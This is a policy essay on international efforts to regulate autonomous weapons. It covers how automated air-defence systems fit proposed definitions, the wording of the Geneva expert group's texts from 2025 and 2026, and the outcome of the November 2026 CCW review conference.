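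Lundgren and Wood propose starting from a broad definition and adding labels for a machine's functions, targets and mobility. They criticise definitions that governments write to suit a political aim. Britain's defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A definition that left out defensive weapons would have a similar effect, because a navy with many automatic defensive guns could claim to have no autonomous weapons. But adjustable definitions would let every government choose the labels it liked, and a treaty needs one meaning for all its members.

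### Air defence as a precedent

Bode and Watts have a different objection to treating air defence as a harmless exception. They argue that decades of using automated air defences have made minimal human control seem normal, although governments never openly debated and agreed on that standard. They say it now influences how much human control is considered acceptable over other weapons.

One reply is that acceptance of minimal human control has stayed narrow. The Phalanx went to sea in 1980, but in 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no offensive weapons other than loitering munitions that could find and attack targets on their own. Buyers of the Super aEgis II asked for safeguards, and after 2003 the US Army added checks before Patriot launches. These choices would be surprising if air defence had made minimal control normal everywhere. A government can accept automatic fire at missiles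 without having to accept it at people or lorries.

The way officials argue still gives Bode and Watts some support. Horowitz, for example, moves from the Phalanx to a missile that cannot be recalled after launch, and finds human judgement in the use of both. Air defence has therefore become a useful argument for accepting less human control over other weapons. It is harder to show that air defence has caused armed forces to give up control, since jamming is a more immediate reason for doing so with drones in Ukraine.

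### The Geneva text of December 2025

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention dates from 1980, and its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The CCW has 128 member countries, and any of them can block a decision.

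In 2023 the members asked the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes such a system as weapons and technology that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set its target parameters, or if it can be used without killing anyone.

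A Phalanx in automatic mode fits this description. The draft does not exempt defensive systems, although one clause allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

The group dropped the controversial word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, and some observers worried that it would narrow the definition, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. For example, if a sailor labels a radar track as hostile and Aegis then fires under a rule that covers hostile tracks, a government could claim that the sailor identified the target and that the system was therefore not autonomous, even though the software decided whether to launch. Sari would drop the word and treat identification as part of selection.

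The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says countries should limit what types of target a weapon can attack, where and for how long it operates, and how many engagements it can carry out alone. It says they should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. A ship gun would meet most of these conditions. The draft also recommends restricting use to "military objects" within a defined perimeter, but it does not completely ban weapons that target people. Acheson reports that some participants asked for such a ban.

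### The Geneva text of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. Paragraph 25, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator, and adds the words "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this definition is far too broad. They read it as including even defences that target only objects, such as guns that shoot at missiles, because debris from a missile can kill people on the ground.

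Before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch put the group's understanding of it on record. According to the United Nations' automatic, unofficial transcript, he explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or main function but had not adopted them.

This is the clearest evidence that the September text does not exempt defensive systems, because defence is a purpose. It also suggests that a weapon with an automatic mode counts as autonomous even if its crew always uses the mode that requires approval. The American directive applies a similar test to semi-autonomous weapons.

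In den Bosch also dealt with groups of targets. A weapon falls outside the description if people have picked a specific group, such as a particular formation, but not if they have only named a class of target and left the machine to find examples. This is close to the American definition and leaves the same uncertainty when a formation of tanks scatters.

The provisions on human control became weaker in the last week of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. But it also says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and that the report lost its references to ethics, design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Predictability also matters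 for defensive systems, as the Patriot crews' experience in 2003 showed.

In den Bosch had already removed a paragraph against countries making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", and that "should" might weaken existing duties, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were willing to continue with the text.

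### What governments said about defence

Türkiye came close to asking for an allowance for defence. At the meeting where In den Bosch explained paragraph 25, Türkiye's delegate said one of the provisions did not rule out autonomous functions, "including for self-protection and navigation", as long as they stayed within limits a person had authorised earlier. She added that the references to human control should not require "constant direct human control" throughout a weapon's use.

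That statement is one country's reading of the text and does not create an exemption. "Self-protection" is also a vague term. It would cover a tank's protection system, but a government might also apply it to an attack drone that fires at an air defence radar while flying to its target.

Ukraine's delegate treated defence and attack alike, describing the reduction of bias in these systems as one of the precautions "that must be taken in attack or defense" and asking for the text to use "must" instead of "should" (another United Nations transcript, 2026). Russian drones attack Ukraine's cities, so it has more reason than most countries to want freedom in how it defends itself. Its statement is therefore good evidence that a government can need automatic defences and still accept legal duties for them.

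### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years. The final session ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November. According to Anews, the members gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thoeni, told reporters that the members settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

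The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". Before the conference, it, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They argued that armed forces were already testing and deploying such weapons, and that some countries had used the consensus rule to block progress (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria had warned in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", according to the United Nations transcript.

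At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that Russia did not see "any convincing arguments" for further restrictions or bans. He described human control as important but wanted each country to decide what form it should take, which would make a shared standard difficult to enforce. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Better accuracy might do that, but his statement gave no evidence. During the November conference, Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

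The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. The United States relies on its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows it to treat a ship gun and a tank-hunting drone differently without a treaty. It can also change its rules at any time, as it did in 2023.

The ICRC said it regrets that the conference did not agree to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. It still wants its two proposed bans, with limits on all other autonomous weapons, and urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 countries had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October. That number overstates support for a binding treaty, because the resolution, as the ICRC describes it, calls for negotiating "an instrument", which need not be binding. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were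 among the CCW's 128 members, but a single member's objection can block a decision even when a majority supports it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The experts may also return to the subject of defensive systems because, as Türkiye noted, paragraph 25 leaves room for future understandings. But to exempt defensive systems because of their purpose, the experts would have to adopt the kind of definition they did not adopt in September.
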